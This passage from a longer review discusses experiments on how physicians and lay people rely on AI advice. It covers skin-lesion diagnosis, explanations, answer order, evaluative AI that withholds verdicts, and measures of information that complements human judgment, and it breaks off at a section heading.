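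In the preprint, physicians' accuracy on photographs the AI misclassified changed by 0 to 2 points, depending on the display, and none of the changes was reliable. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, describes their accuracy as steady, which is more accurate than the claim that they benefited even when the AI was wrong.

Steady accuracy is also weaker evidence that people resisted bad advice when few of their initial answers were correct. Lay people started at about 70% accuracy, but physicians started at 11.5%, so on most photographs the physicians had no correct diagnosis to abandon. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate.

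Because the two tasks were not comparable, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed as deferential anyone who correctly diagnosed some photographs where the AI was right but none where it was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential people was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.04). This fits the idea that experience helps people resist bad advice. But a student who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis but gave a different wrong one could also count as deferential, so the measure partly reflects how much people know.

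Written reasons may also have made physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Among those who saw the reasons, more confident physicians tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), whereas without AI there was almost no relation (0.08). This would help a doctor decide when to refer a patient to a dermatologist.

According to Xu, quoted by Columbia DBMI, an expert can evaluate an explanation against existing knowledge, but for a less experienced person it "may become part of the evidence". The family doctor who reads "irregular border" can look at the forearm and judge whether the border is irregular enough to matter. A patient who reads it may not know how uneven the edge of a harmless mole can be. The patient then treats the sentence as a new reason to believe the verdict, although the language model wrote it to explain that verdict.

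### Does it matter who answers first?

In both experiments, some participants answered alone, then saw the AI's output and answered again. Others had the output on screen when they first answered, and answered again after it disappeared.

Whether people saw the AI's output first or second made no reliable difference to their final accuracy, which differed by half a percentage point for lay people and 2 points for physicians. Taking the output away did little to undo its influence. Among lay people who saw it first, accuracy changed by 0.2 points when they reconsidered without it.

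The main reason to ask people to answer before they see the AI's answer is that they may defer to it less. When the AI came first, the share of deferential lay people was about 8 percentage points higher on average across the four displays. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group given written reasons. Columbia DBMI describes this as "particularly strong deference", but the preprint reports no significant difference between the two orders for lay people or physicians. Each person saw only two or three photographs that the AI had misclassified, so deference is hard to measure precisely.

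According to the abstract of the study's preprint, seeing the AI's output first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. In the published abstract, the claim is only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The weaker wording fits the data better. Asking for the doctor's opinion before showing the 80% is still an easy precaution, and it also records what the doctor thought independently.

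### When two verdicts from the same model agree

Text can also persuade when several parts of a display seem to support each other. Mishra and colleagues tested this with 240 people in Germany and Austria, who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 real listings with photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts had already determined the correct answers.

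The researchers asked GPT-5.1 about each listing three times. One request included only the photographs and the price, another only the specifications and the price, and the third included everything. Participants always saw the overall verdict from the third request. Some also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, some saw written reasons, and some saw both.

| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
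|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with written reasons | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with written reasons | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Written reasons improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, a small but statistically reliable gain, because people followed correct advice more often. People also rejected wrong advice slightly less often, but that fall could be due to chance. Separate verdicts also made people follow correct advice more often, but they reliably reduced the rejection of wrong advice, and their effect on overall accuracy was too small to be sure of.

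Participants in every group were poor at telling right advice from wrong. The averages give a d′ of between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 is guessing. More information mainly led people to agree with the AI more, which raised their accuracy because the AI was right 75% of the time. If it had been right only half the time and people had reacted the same way, the gains and losses would almost have cancelled out. Even the best group was right only 66.9% of the time, below the 75% they would have scored by always following the AI.

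For listings where the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict, showing people this agreement made them more likely to follow right advice (80% of the time, up from 71%) but less likely to reject wrong advice (25%, down from 37.5%). When the two verdicts conflicted, showing both made almost no difference.

Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that agreement carried no information about whether the advice was correct. The separate verdicts agreed on 24 of the 48 listings with correct advice and on 8 of the 16 with wrong advice. Because agreement was equally common in both groups, its likelihood ratio was 1, and it should not have changed anyone's confidence in the advice.

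In ordinary use, agreement may well be informative, and people could reasonably take some notice of it. The participants never learned whether their decisions were correct, so they could not discover that it was useless here. The wrong advice also came from a small set of listings, eight with agreement and eight without. Still, two verdicts from the same model are not independent, because both come from the same training and both requests included the asking price.

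A skin display could create the same impression. Suppose one line reads "Photograph: melanoma" and another reads "Patient's notes: melanoma", with a fluent paragraph under each. If one language model produced both, it may have made the same mistake in each. The doctor could then count the same evidence twice, as with similar photographs chosen by the classifier's own network.

### Checking the reasons against the evidence

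People may treat written reasons differently when they can easily read the evidence behind them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. Sun, a co-author, reprints the study as a chapter of the thesis on varied explanations. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to read the two documents the model had used, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

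One group saw only a restatement of the verdict and certainty, with no reasons. A second group saw ordinary reasons for the verdict. A third saw reasons for the model's level of certainty, produced by a method meant to be more faithful. That method first finds passages in the claim and the documents that agree or conflict and that affect the model's certainty, then asks the model to describe their effect.

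The two kinds of text can differ greatly, as they did for the claim that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as people had spent building it. The model classified this claim as false. The ordinary explanation said that the claim distorted a quotation, and that a turbine on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. The explanation of certainty cited a headline denying that a professor had said windmills would "never generate" that energy. It presented the headline as evidence against the claim and a fragment of the same headline as evidence for it. This explanation may be closer to how the model processed the words, but it is much harder to follow. Some participants found such explanations contradictory and confusing.

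| What people saw | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further reasons | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Neither kind of text reliably changed how often people used the AI's verdicts, right or wrong. d′ was about 1.0 in all three groups, much higher than for the used cars. Warren and colleagues conclude that written reasons need not cause over-reliance when people can inspect the evidence. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show what would have happened without the documents, because everyone had them. People could also choose to do more research, which let them decline a verdict without deciding that it was wrong.

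Participants reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and only three people never opened one. In earlier studies that supplied links to outside sources, people clicked the links only 10% to 28% of the time. Putting the documents in the same window probably made checking easier, although these participants also had little else to do.

People used the documents to check the AI's reasons as well as the claim. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Others lost trust in a verdict when it contradicted the documents. Even wrong explanations were useful here, because they gave people something specific to compare with the documents.

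But written reasons also made people check the documents less, as the last column of the table shows. Some may have found what they needed in the summary and saved time without any loss. But people who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less, so the people most likely to accept its mistakes were also less likely to look for them. Giving people the evidence also has risks. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

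The doctor can compare the words "irregular border" with the mark on the forearm. This check is less conclusive than checking a claim against a document that directly contradicts it, because an irregular border doesn't settle whether a mark is a melanoma. Written reasons are easiest to verify when they point to something that settles the question. The used-car buyers could also see the photographs and specifications, but they still missed most of the AI's errors, perhaps because a photograph of a car doesn't show what the car is worth.

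Warren and colleagues first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true or false. In early trials, people often concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI's verdict or explanation, since they could answer from the documents alone. The researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to get people to consider the AI's output.

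## What if the system gives evidence and leaves the verdict to the person?

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that decision aids should direct people to the evidence instead of a verdict, as the documents did in the early fact-checking trials. Under this proposal, called evaluative AI, a program gives evidence for and against whichever answer the person is considering, usually without recommending one.

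### The case for withholding a recommendation

Miller's argument starts from field studies by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, who found that experts use intuition to pick a few likely answers and then check them one at a time. A doctor who glances at the forearm may think "mole" at once, then look for anything that doesn't fit. Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly and those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. The best trainees settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it.

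Miller's next premise is that a recommendation interrupts this process. The doctor was trying to work out what the mark is, but a screen that shows "80% melanoma", followed by reasons, also makes them judge whether the program's reasoning is sound. It may fix their attention on melanoma before they have tested their own idea.

The reasons also support only one answer. They explain why the mark looks like a melanoma and perhaps why it isn't a mole, but they don't help a doctor who still suspects a mole test that suspicion. Miller concludes that the program should provide evidence for and against any answer and let the doctor choose which answers to examine.

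This conclusion goes further than the premises. They support showing evidence about every possible answer, which a program could do while also giving its verdict. To justify hiding the verdict, experiments would have to show that people use the evidence worse when they can see the verdict. Miller proposes hiding it only for decisions with medium or high stakes that come up rarely enough to leave time for thought. A plain recommendation may be better when time is short or little is at stake.

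### What the doctor would see

Suppose the clinic uses a version of the skin classifier that distinguishes several conditions. The screen lists the conditions the classifier can't rule out, without percentages: melanoma, mole and seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). The doctor suspects a mole and selects it. The screen shows the even colour as evidence for a mole, and the asymmetrical shape and irregular border as evidence against. The doctor had noticed the asymmetry but not the border, so they look at the forearm again and see that the border is irregular.

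They now select melanoma and compare it with each alternative diagnosis. Each number in this invented example is the factor by which a feature multiplies the odds of melanoma against that alternative.

| Feature in the photograph | Melanoma against mole | Melanoma against keratosis |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetrical shape | × 3 | × 1.5 |
| Irregular border | × 2 | × 1 |
| Even colour | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| All three, if independent | × 3 | × 1.5 |

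The photograph favours melanoma over a mole but barely distinguishes melanoma from a keratosis. Keratoses often feel waxy, so the doctor runs a finger over the mark, which the program couldn't do. It isn't waxy, and the patient says it has grown. The doctor decides on melanoma. The screen listed the asymmetry, so the doctor also knows not to count it again.

Miller's sketch of such a screen narrows seven skin conditions to three. For basal cell carcinoma, it lists the evidence in favour (location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against (asymmetrical shape, itching and recent change of colour).

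Zheng, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making*, built a prototype that also lets the doctor correct the evidence. It uses conformal prediction to list candidate diagnoses and updates the list after each correction. In their example, melanoma appears as a candidate only after the user corrects a feature. Blue points mark evidence the user has confirmed, and grey points mark unchecked evidence. Zheng and colleagues had not yet tested the prototype with dermatologists.

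A doctor may also accept that a feature is present but consider it irrelevant. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, account for this by multiplying each feature's weight of evidence by the importance the person gives it. In their example, a clinician should multiply the weight for dense hair by zero, however large that weight is. This is a real problem because *Domain 2*, the supplement to a study of skin cancer diagnosis, includes hair among the seven features that the study's display used as evidence.

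### Better decisions about house prices

Le and colleagues tested evaluative AI with 302 lay people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about the house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's answer and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which answer it concerned. The evaluative AI group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no recommendation.

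Participants stated how likely each price was, and the researchers calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated likelihood and the truth. Lower scores are better. An answer given a 70% likelihood scores 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance and under-reliance by checking whether people's answers matched the AI's, even in the groups that never saw the AI's answers.

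| What people saw | Brier score | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| The same evidence without the answer | 0.30 | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence about all three prices | 0.27 | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

The evaluative group made slightly but reliably better decisions than both other groups and took no longer. They were also better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They chose its answer 76% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a gap of 22 points before rounding. The gap was 8 points for people who saw a recommendation.

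It isn't clear that hiding the verdict produced this benefit. The evaluative group also saw evidence about three prices instead of one, and nobody saw all that evidence together with a recommendation. Participants could still work out the AI's verdict from the charts, because the three prices were equally common and so the verdict was the price with the most evidence in its favour overall.

The AI was also wrong on half of the houses, by design. With an AI that was right more than about 76% of the time, recommendations would produce more correct decisions than the evaluative display, assuming that people behaved the same way and that everyone who rejected a wrong answer then chose the right one.

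In a follow-up, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. Those with evidence about every price relied on it more often than the other groups, and some noticed when two prices had equally strong support. People who saw evidence without knowing which answer it concerned often ignored it. But for one house, the evidence was entirely positive for a medium price and strongly negative for a high one, and everyone chose medium even though the right answer was high.

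### An independent test finds no benefit

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reported a second test later that year. In it, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. They saw 20 facts about each individual, such as age, education and number of children, and received a larger bonus for more accurate estimates.

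The evaluative group could click two buttons to see the evidence for and against a high income. Other groups saw the evidence automatically, a recommended probability, both or neither.

| What people saw | Brier score | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
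| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

Kornowicz did not reproduce the improvement. The evaluative group had the worst average score, although the differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.15). All three groups with evidence were slower than people who had no help or only a recommendation, and these differences were reliable. People did not report that the evidence made the task more demanding.

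Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group looked at evidence in every round. When describing their reasoning, people in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the individuals, compared with 3.1 among people without AI. One would expect them to mention more facts if the design had made them think harder about the case, though people with an AI may have written about its evidence instead.

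The two experiments differ enough that both results could be right. Le and colleagues showed the evidence by default, so their participants were less likely to overlook it. They also offered three possible answers. When there are only two, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so examining the rival adds little. Kornowicz's AI, which had a Brier score of 0.178, was barely better than unaided people. Four estimates per person also give a noisy measure of ability, and the sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but might have missed a small one. Still, the group whose display was most like Le and colleagues' successful one, with the evidence always visible, did not reliably do better than people who had no AI.

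### Newer tests

Miller returned to the question in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), which asked 290 people in the United Kingdom to decide whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some worked without help, and some explored the evidence without a recommendation. Three other groups received recommendations that were right 70% of the time. One of these groups saw only the recommendation, one also saw an explanation, and one also had a tool for exploring other interpretations.

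The groups did not differ reliably in accuracy or sensitivity (d′), but people who explored evidence without a verdict took about two thirds longer per decision than those who received only a recommendation (48.5 seconds versus 28.9).

Benk and Miller argue that the designs still affected how people decided. They measured the criterion, *c*, which shows how much evidence someone needs before answering yes:

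c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A lower *c* means that a person says yes more readily, whether or not the theme is there. Compared with working alone, a recommendation lowered *c* by 0.19, a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34, and a recommendation with the exploration tool by 0.21. Evidence without a verdict lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance. These results are the most direct support for hiding the verdict, because adding evidence to a recommendation did not remove the recommendation's effect on *c*. But the support is weak, because the estimates of 0.09 and 0.19 each have a standard error of about 0.06, so the true difference between giving only evidence and giving only a recommendation may be very small.

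A lower criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. People working alone in this experiment leaned strongly towards answering "no", and some of them may have been too cautious. A doctor with a low criterion would mistake more harmless moles for melanomas but miss fewer cancers, which may be a good trade-off. But a display could change this balance without the doctor noticing or choosing it.

Evidence from specialists gives less support for leaving out the recommendation. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 12 simulated cases involving children to 35 clinicians who treat severe injuries. The clinicians had about two minutes per case to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases a display collected the important findings as they came in. In others it also gave recommendations, three quarters of which were correct.

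With both findings and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI, a reliable improvement. With findings alone, they were 1.26 times as high, but that increase could be due to chance. So could the difference between the two displays. Neither display slowed the clinicians down. The study did not fully test evaluative AI, because it did not sort the findings into evidence for and against each treatment, and Miller never intended the approach for emergencies.

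### Judging first, waiting or asking

Some designs, called cognitive forcing, keep the verdict but try to make people think before they accept it. Miller describes an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) that tested three of them. People either gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance somewhat compared with ordinary explanations, but did not significantly improve overall performance. Participants also liked them least.

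That dislike contrasts with what people say they want. At a talk, Miller asked more than a hundred people to choose between a friend who always gives an opinion and one who points out the strengths and weaknesses of their own ideas. Only three chose the friend who always gives an opinion.

The reduction in over-reliance doesn't appear in every study. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested three forcing designs with 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the designs reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations, and they worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

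Answering first does not always protect people from bad advice either. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people 20 questions each about meals for someone with diabetes. People answered each question alone before seeing the AI's suggestion. When their first answer was correct and the suggestion was wrong, they abandoned their answer 94 times out of 203. When their first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, they switched 200 times out of 481. Their overall accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, while the AI was right 78% of the time. Prompting people to reflect further, such as by having the AI ask them questions or asking how confident they were, did not significantly improve accuracy.

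In other settings, people hold on to their first answers too firmly. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer. People kept their correct judgment in 80% of cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it, but adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it was right and they were wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, keeping their first answers caused more errors than it prevented. The trauma clinicians behaved similarly. When a correct recommendation arrived after they had made the wrong treatment decision, they changed the decision 15 times and kept it 51 times.

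When decisions are urgent, a delayed recommendation can also come too late. The clinicians saw recommendations only at the end of each case, and by then they had already moved on from about a third of the decisions. Mastrianni and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people under time pressure were faster, and about as accurate, when they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding rather than afterwards. Without time pressure, judging first may still make people defer less to the AI. Zewe reports this effect in the dermatology trial, though the difference was not reliable.

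### Does hiding the verdict waste it?

The main objection is that an accurate verdict is valuable information, and a list of candidates without percentages doesn't show how strongly the program favours one of them. The experiments give this objection some support. Recommendations alone gave the best average score in Kornowicz's study, and the clinicians improved reliably only when they received recommendations. However, neither experiment found a reliable difference between recommendations and evidence alone.

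One reply is that the evidence can itself convey the verdict, since a doctor who sees the weight of every feature and the starting odds can work out the program's probability. But evidence this complete can also mislead people just like a verdict, which happened with the house that everyone misjudged. If the screen shows less, the doctor is less exposed to the program's errors but also learns less from its correct answers.

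One objection is that people may not look at the evidence. Miller replies that they will engage more when they control what they examine and the program fits the way they already think. Kornowicz's participants had that control, but more than a third of them still left the evidence unopened at least once. An obvious remedy is to display the evidence automatically, and a short list may be enough. In one version of the skin tool by Le and colleagues, a model with seven features classified about as accurately as the original network, which used 2,048.

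People may also learn from doing more of the work themselves. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment on nutrition in which people learned from explanations without recommendations but learned nothing when a recommendation followed their own decision. Such learning would matter to a trainee doctor even if it didn't improve the current diagnosis. However, Le and colleagues point out that the AI in that experiment was always right, so people never had to cope with misleading evidence.

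The AI's verdict can also be used without showing it to the person. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately, and that a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides when they disagree. They simulated this with the recorded decisions, and it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all 10 datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It did worse than advice when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. It also required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and a family doctor working alone may not be able to get one.

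Miller suggests a less demanding compromise, in which the program shows nothing at first and intervenes only if its result strongly conflicts with the person's answer. If the doctor entered "mole" and the program's score for melanoma was 80%, the program would prompt them to consider melanoma and show the evidence for it. If they entered "melanoma", they would see no verdict.

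## Can an explanation be aimed at what the person has missed?

When the program's score conflicts with the doctor's answer, the doctor learns that they may have overlooked something, but not what. To show what that might be, a display needs an estimate of what the doctor already knows. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from people's past judgments, calculates how much a program could add, and highlights the features responsible.

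### When the less accurate program helps more

Their measure, human-complementary information value, compares two best cases:

value of a signal = best score achievable with the person's judgment and the signal − best score achievable with the person's judgment alone

The signal can be a program's output or a single feature of the case, and the score can be accuracy or any other rule for rating decisions. "Best achievable" means the score an ideal decision-maker would get if they knew how every combination of judgment and signal relates to the truth.

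Suppose a clinic is choosing between an older and a newer program and tests both on 100 skin marks. The doctor feels sure about half of them. The table shows how many answers are correct.

| | Doctor sure (50 marks) | Doctor unsure (50 marks) | Alone (100 marks) | Best result with the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 45 | 25 | 70 | – |
| Older program | 38 | 37 | 75 | 82 |
| Newer program | 44 | 34 | 78 | 79 |

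If the errors are spread evenly over melanomas and moles, the best method is to keep the doctor's answer when the doctor is sure and use the program's answer otherwise. With the older program, this gives 45 + 37 = 82 correct answers, 12 more than the doctor gets alone. The newer program is more accurate alone but helps less, because it is mostly right on cases the doctor already gets right. The best result with it is 79, a gain of 9.

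These values are upper limits on the actual gain. Amin and colleagues, who developed the model of overlapping evidence, proved that for squared error and similar measures, the actual gain equals this value minus a penalty for mistakes people make when combining evidence. If the penalty is larger than the value, people do worse with the program than without it.

### From a score to its features

The clinic's comparison covers all 100 marks, but a doctor needs to know about one. Guo and colleagues therefore also define a value for a single output. For a score of 80%, they take past marks with the same score and calculate how much that score could have improved the best decisions based on people's own judgments.

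ILIV-SHAP (ILIV is short for "instance-level information value") divides this value among the features. Ordinary SHAP averages how much each feature changes the score. ILIV-SHAP averages how much each feature changes the value of the score to the person:

contribution = average of (value of the score with the feature − value of the score without it)

In the invented example below, doctors nearly always notice an asymmetrical shape but often overlook a faint grey pattern. Value means the reduction in average squared error.

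| Features the program uses | Melanoma score | Value added to the doctor's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 0 |
| Asymmetry only | 60% | 0.01 |
| Grey pattern only | 40% | 0.06 |
| Both | 80% | 0.07 |

Ordinary SHAP attributes 40 percentage points to the asymmetry and 20 to the grey pattern. ILIV-SHAP gives them values of 0.01 and 0.06, so the display would highlight the grey pattern, even though the asymmetry raised the score more. The doctor can't tell from the 0.06 whether the pattern favours melanoma or a mole, so the display still needs the ordinary SHAP values beside the highlights. ILIV-SHAP also has SHAP's difficulties, including the need to fill in absent features.

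### The records it needs

The calculation needs past cases with the program's output, a judgment that someone made without the program, and the true outcome. It has four steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the human judgment alone.
2. Fit another that predicts it from the judgment and the program's output together.
3. For each case, find the best decision according to each model and score it against the true outcome.
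4. Average the difference between the two scores.

Developers also have to check that the models' probabilities are calibrated and that the result holds on cases they didn't use for fitting.

The human judgments are likely to be the hardest part to obtain. Once a clinic uses the program routinely, few doctors record an opinion without it. Doctors also seldom send marks they consider harmless to a laboratory for a definite diagnosis. The records need enough detail too, because the method assumes that any information people use will show up as differences in their judgments. If doctors record only "melanoma" or "mole", a doctor who noticed the grey pattern and still answered "mole" looks the same as one who never saw it.

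### House prices with two meaningless features

Guo and colleagues tested the highlights on 421 online participants in the United States. Each person estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six facts, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. The researchers made two of the facts, the year of remodelling and the rating of the materials, uninterpretable by renaming them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changing their scales.

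One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that both had an average error of about 14%. By the measure, the six-feature AI could reduce the error achievable from people's estimates alone by 4.6 percentage points, and the four-feature AI could reduce it by 2.0.

One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw each feature's SHAP value in dollars, and a third saw the SHAP values with highlights on the features ILIV-SHAP rated most useful. The table shows the drop in people's average error, in percentage points, after they revised their estimates.

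| What people saw | AI with six features | AI with four features |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Prediction and SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| Prediction, SHAP and highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

With the six-feature AI, the highlights improved on ordinary SHAP by about 1.1 points (p = 0.002). People who saw them did not end up closer to the AI's predictions on average, so simply copying the AI probably doesn't explain the gain. With the four-feature AI, people who saw highlights improved 0.9 points less than people with ordinary SHAP. Perhaps the highlights led them to count familiar facts twice, but the experiment didn't test this. The significance tests treat each person's 12 estimates as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

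The experiment gives little support to the idea that the measure can identify which AI will help people more. Averaged over the three displays, error fell by 6.24 points with the six-feature AI and 5.96 with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.555). Without highlights, people did slightly better with the AI that had less to add.

Existing data on 1,088 people also show a looser link than one would hope between how much the AI had to add and how much people improved. Across four kinds of question, people improved most on those about art, where the AI had the most to add. But they improved least on questions about census data and more than twice as much on questions about cities, even though the AI had more to add on the census questions.

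Guo and colleagues call the house-price experiment a proof of concept because they built the missing information into it. Nobody could interpret Feature X, so people could learn from a highlight on it only that the AI had information they didn't. By contrast, a doctor who sees a highlight on a grey pattern can look for the pattern on the forearm again.

### What radiologists and video viewers left unused

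The measure can also find unused information in existing records. Guo and colleagues applied it to chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using blood tests to determine which patients had a heart problem. They compared radiologists' written reports with the output of five image classifiers. Each classifier's output contained at least 20% of the total available value that the reports had not captured, and the reports added something to every classifier.

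One classifier, a VisionTransformer, added the most to the radiologists' reports regardless of how the researchers weighed missed cases against false alarms. A hospital could therefore prefer it without first agreeing on how to weigh them. However, the analysis may exaggerate what the radiologists missed, because software reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", discarding much of what the radiologist wrote. The researchers also did not test whether radiologists would make better use of one classifier than another.

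The other analysis used 5,524 people's judgments of whether videos were deepfakes (fakes made with AI). An AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available value, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgments still contained only about 30%.

People underused some clues, such as a flickering face. Knowing whether a video had one would have added more to people's judgments than to the AI's predictions, which already reflected much of this information. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) recommends focusing explanations on such clues. Seeing the predictions alone barely changed how much most clues could still add to people's judgments, which suggests that people followed the AI to some extent without looking at the video differently.

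### Training a program on what people overlook

Highlights can draw attention only to information that a program already uses. Alex Moehring, a co-author of the radiology experiment with bare probabilities, suggested to Krass that developers could train AI to focus on what people aren't already focusing on. The AI's evidence would then be independent of people's by design. If the prior odds were even, the doctor could multiply the program's odds by their own. But the program's score would no longer be its best overall estimate, and the doctor would have to know that.

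*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) describes a different arrangement, in which a program trained to make up for people's weaknesses either classifies a case itself or refers it to a person. The program learns simultaneously how to classify cases and which ones to refer. Its errors count for less on cases it is likely to refer, so training focuses on the rest.

They tested this on 127 slides of lymph-node tissue that pathologists had checked for cancer under time pressure. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell within a group containing 10% of the slides. A program trained in the usual way was wrong on 29% of that group, and the one trained for teamwork was wrong on none. In exchange, the teamwork program made more errors than the usual one on slides that the pathologists almost always got right.

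The group contained only about 13 slides, and the combined penalty for errors and consultations fell by 2%. The benefit was larger when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm, and for simple models, which can't learn everything and have to give up accuracy on some cases. A powerful modern classifier may therefore gain less from this training.

Specialising has another drawback when people see the program's advice and decide for themselves. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, argue that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel confident, and then ignore it when they need help. They propose training two models, one to imitate people's answers where people are confident and one to be right where they are unsure. The user sees the answer of whichever model is more confident.

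They tried this on photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds.

| Training | AI alone | Simulated person with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| For overall accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| For cases where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Two models, chosen by confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The model trained on difficult cases was the least accurate on its own, but it helped the simulated person slightly more than the ordinary model did. No real users took part in this test. The simulation assumed that people keep their own answer when they are confident, and that when they are not, they follow the AI more often if it agrees with their confident answers. The advantage of using two models depends heavily on that assumption, and the simulated team still did worse than the two models without the person.

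A model that imitates doctors can also mislead them by repeating their mistakes. If doctors are often confident that a certain kind of melanoma is a mole, the model will learn to answer "mole" too. A doctor who makes that mistake would see the same answer from the program, but the match is no evidence that the answer is right.

### Answering a mistake in advance

An explanation can also address the wrong answer a person is likely to give. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, do this in four steps:

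1. One model chooses the answer to recommend.
2. Another, trained on people's unaided answers, predicts what a typical person would choose instead.
3. The program finds the respects in which the two choices differ.
4. A language model turns those differences into a short text.

In their experiment, 628 online participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, aged 62, who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The display recommended pilates for her. Its explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed all the reasons for pilates and didn't mention resistance training.

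Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with help, then five more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. The last column of the table adjusts for how well people did at the start.

| What people saw | Wrong suggestions followed | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 58% | 47% |
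| Contrast with a random answer | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, given first | 59% | 43% |

People who saw the predicted contrast learned more than those who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). They were tested immediately afterwards, so the learning may not last. The predicted contrast didn't improve accuracy while the AI was helping. People were right 56% of the time with it and 58% with an ordinary explanation, both below the AI's own 71%.

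Contrasts had little chance to reduce over-reliance in this experiment. When the AI was wrong, it recommended an exercise that people were likely to choose by mistake and contrasted it with an even less suitable one, so neither exercise shown was correct. A contrast that includes the right answer might work better.

Buçinca and colleagues expect contrasts to be most useful when there are many possible answers. When the only options are melanoma and mole, the alternative is obvious, but a doctor's reason for choosing it may not be. A display might show that the mark's even colour suggests a mole, then highlight the grey pattern that a doctor relying on colour could miss.

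### Does the average person resemble the user?

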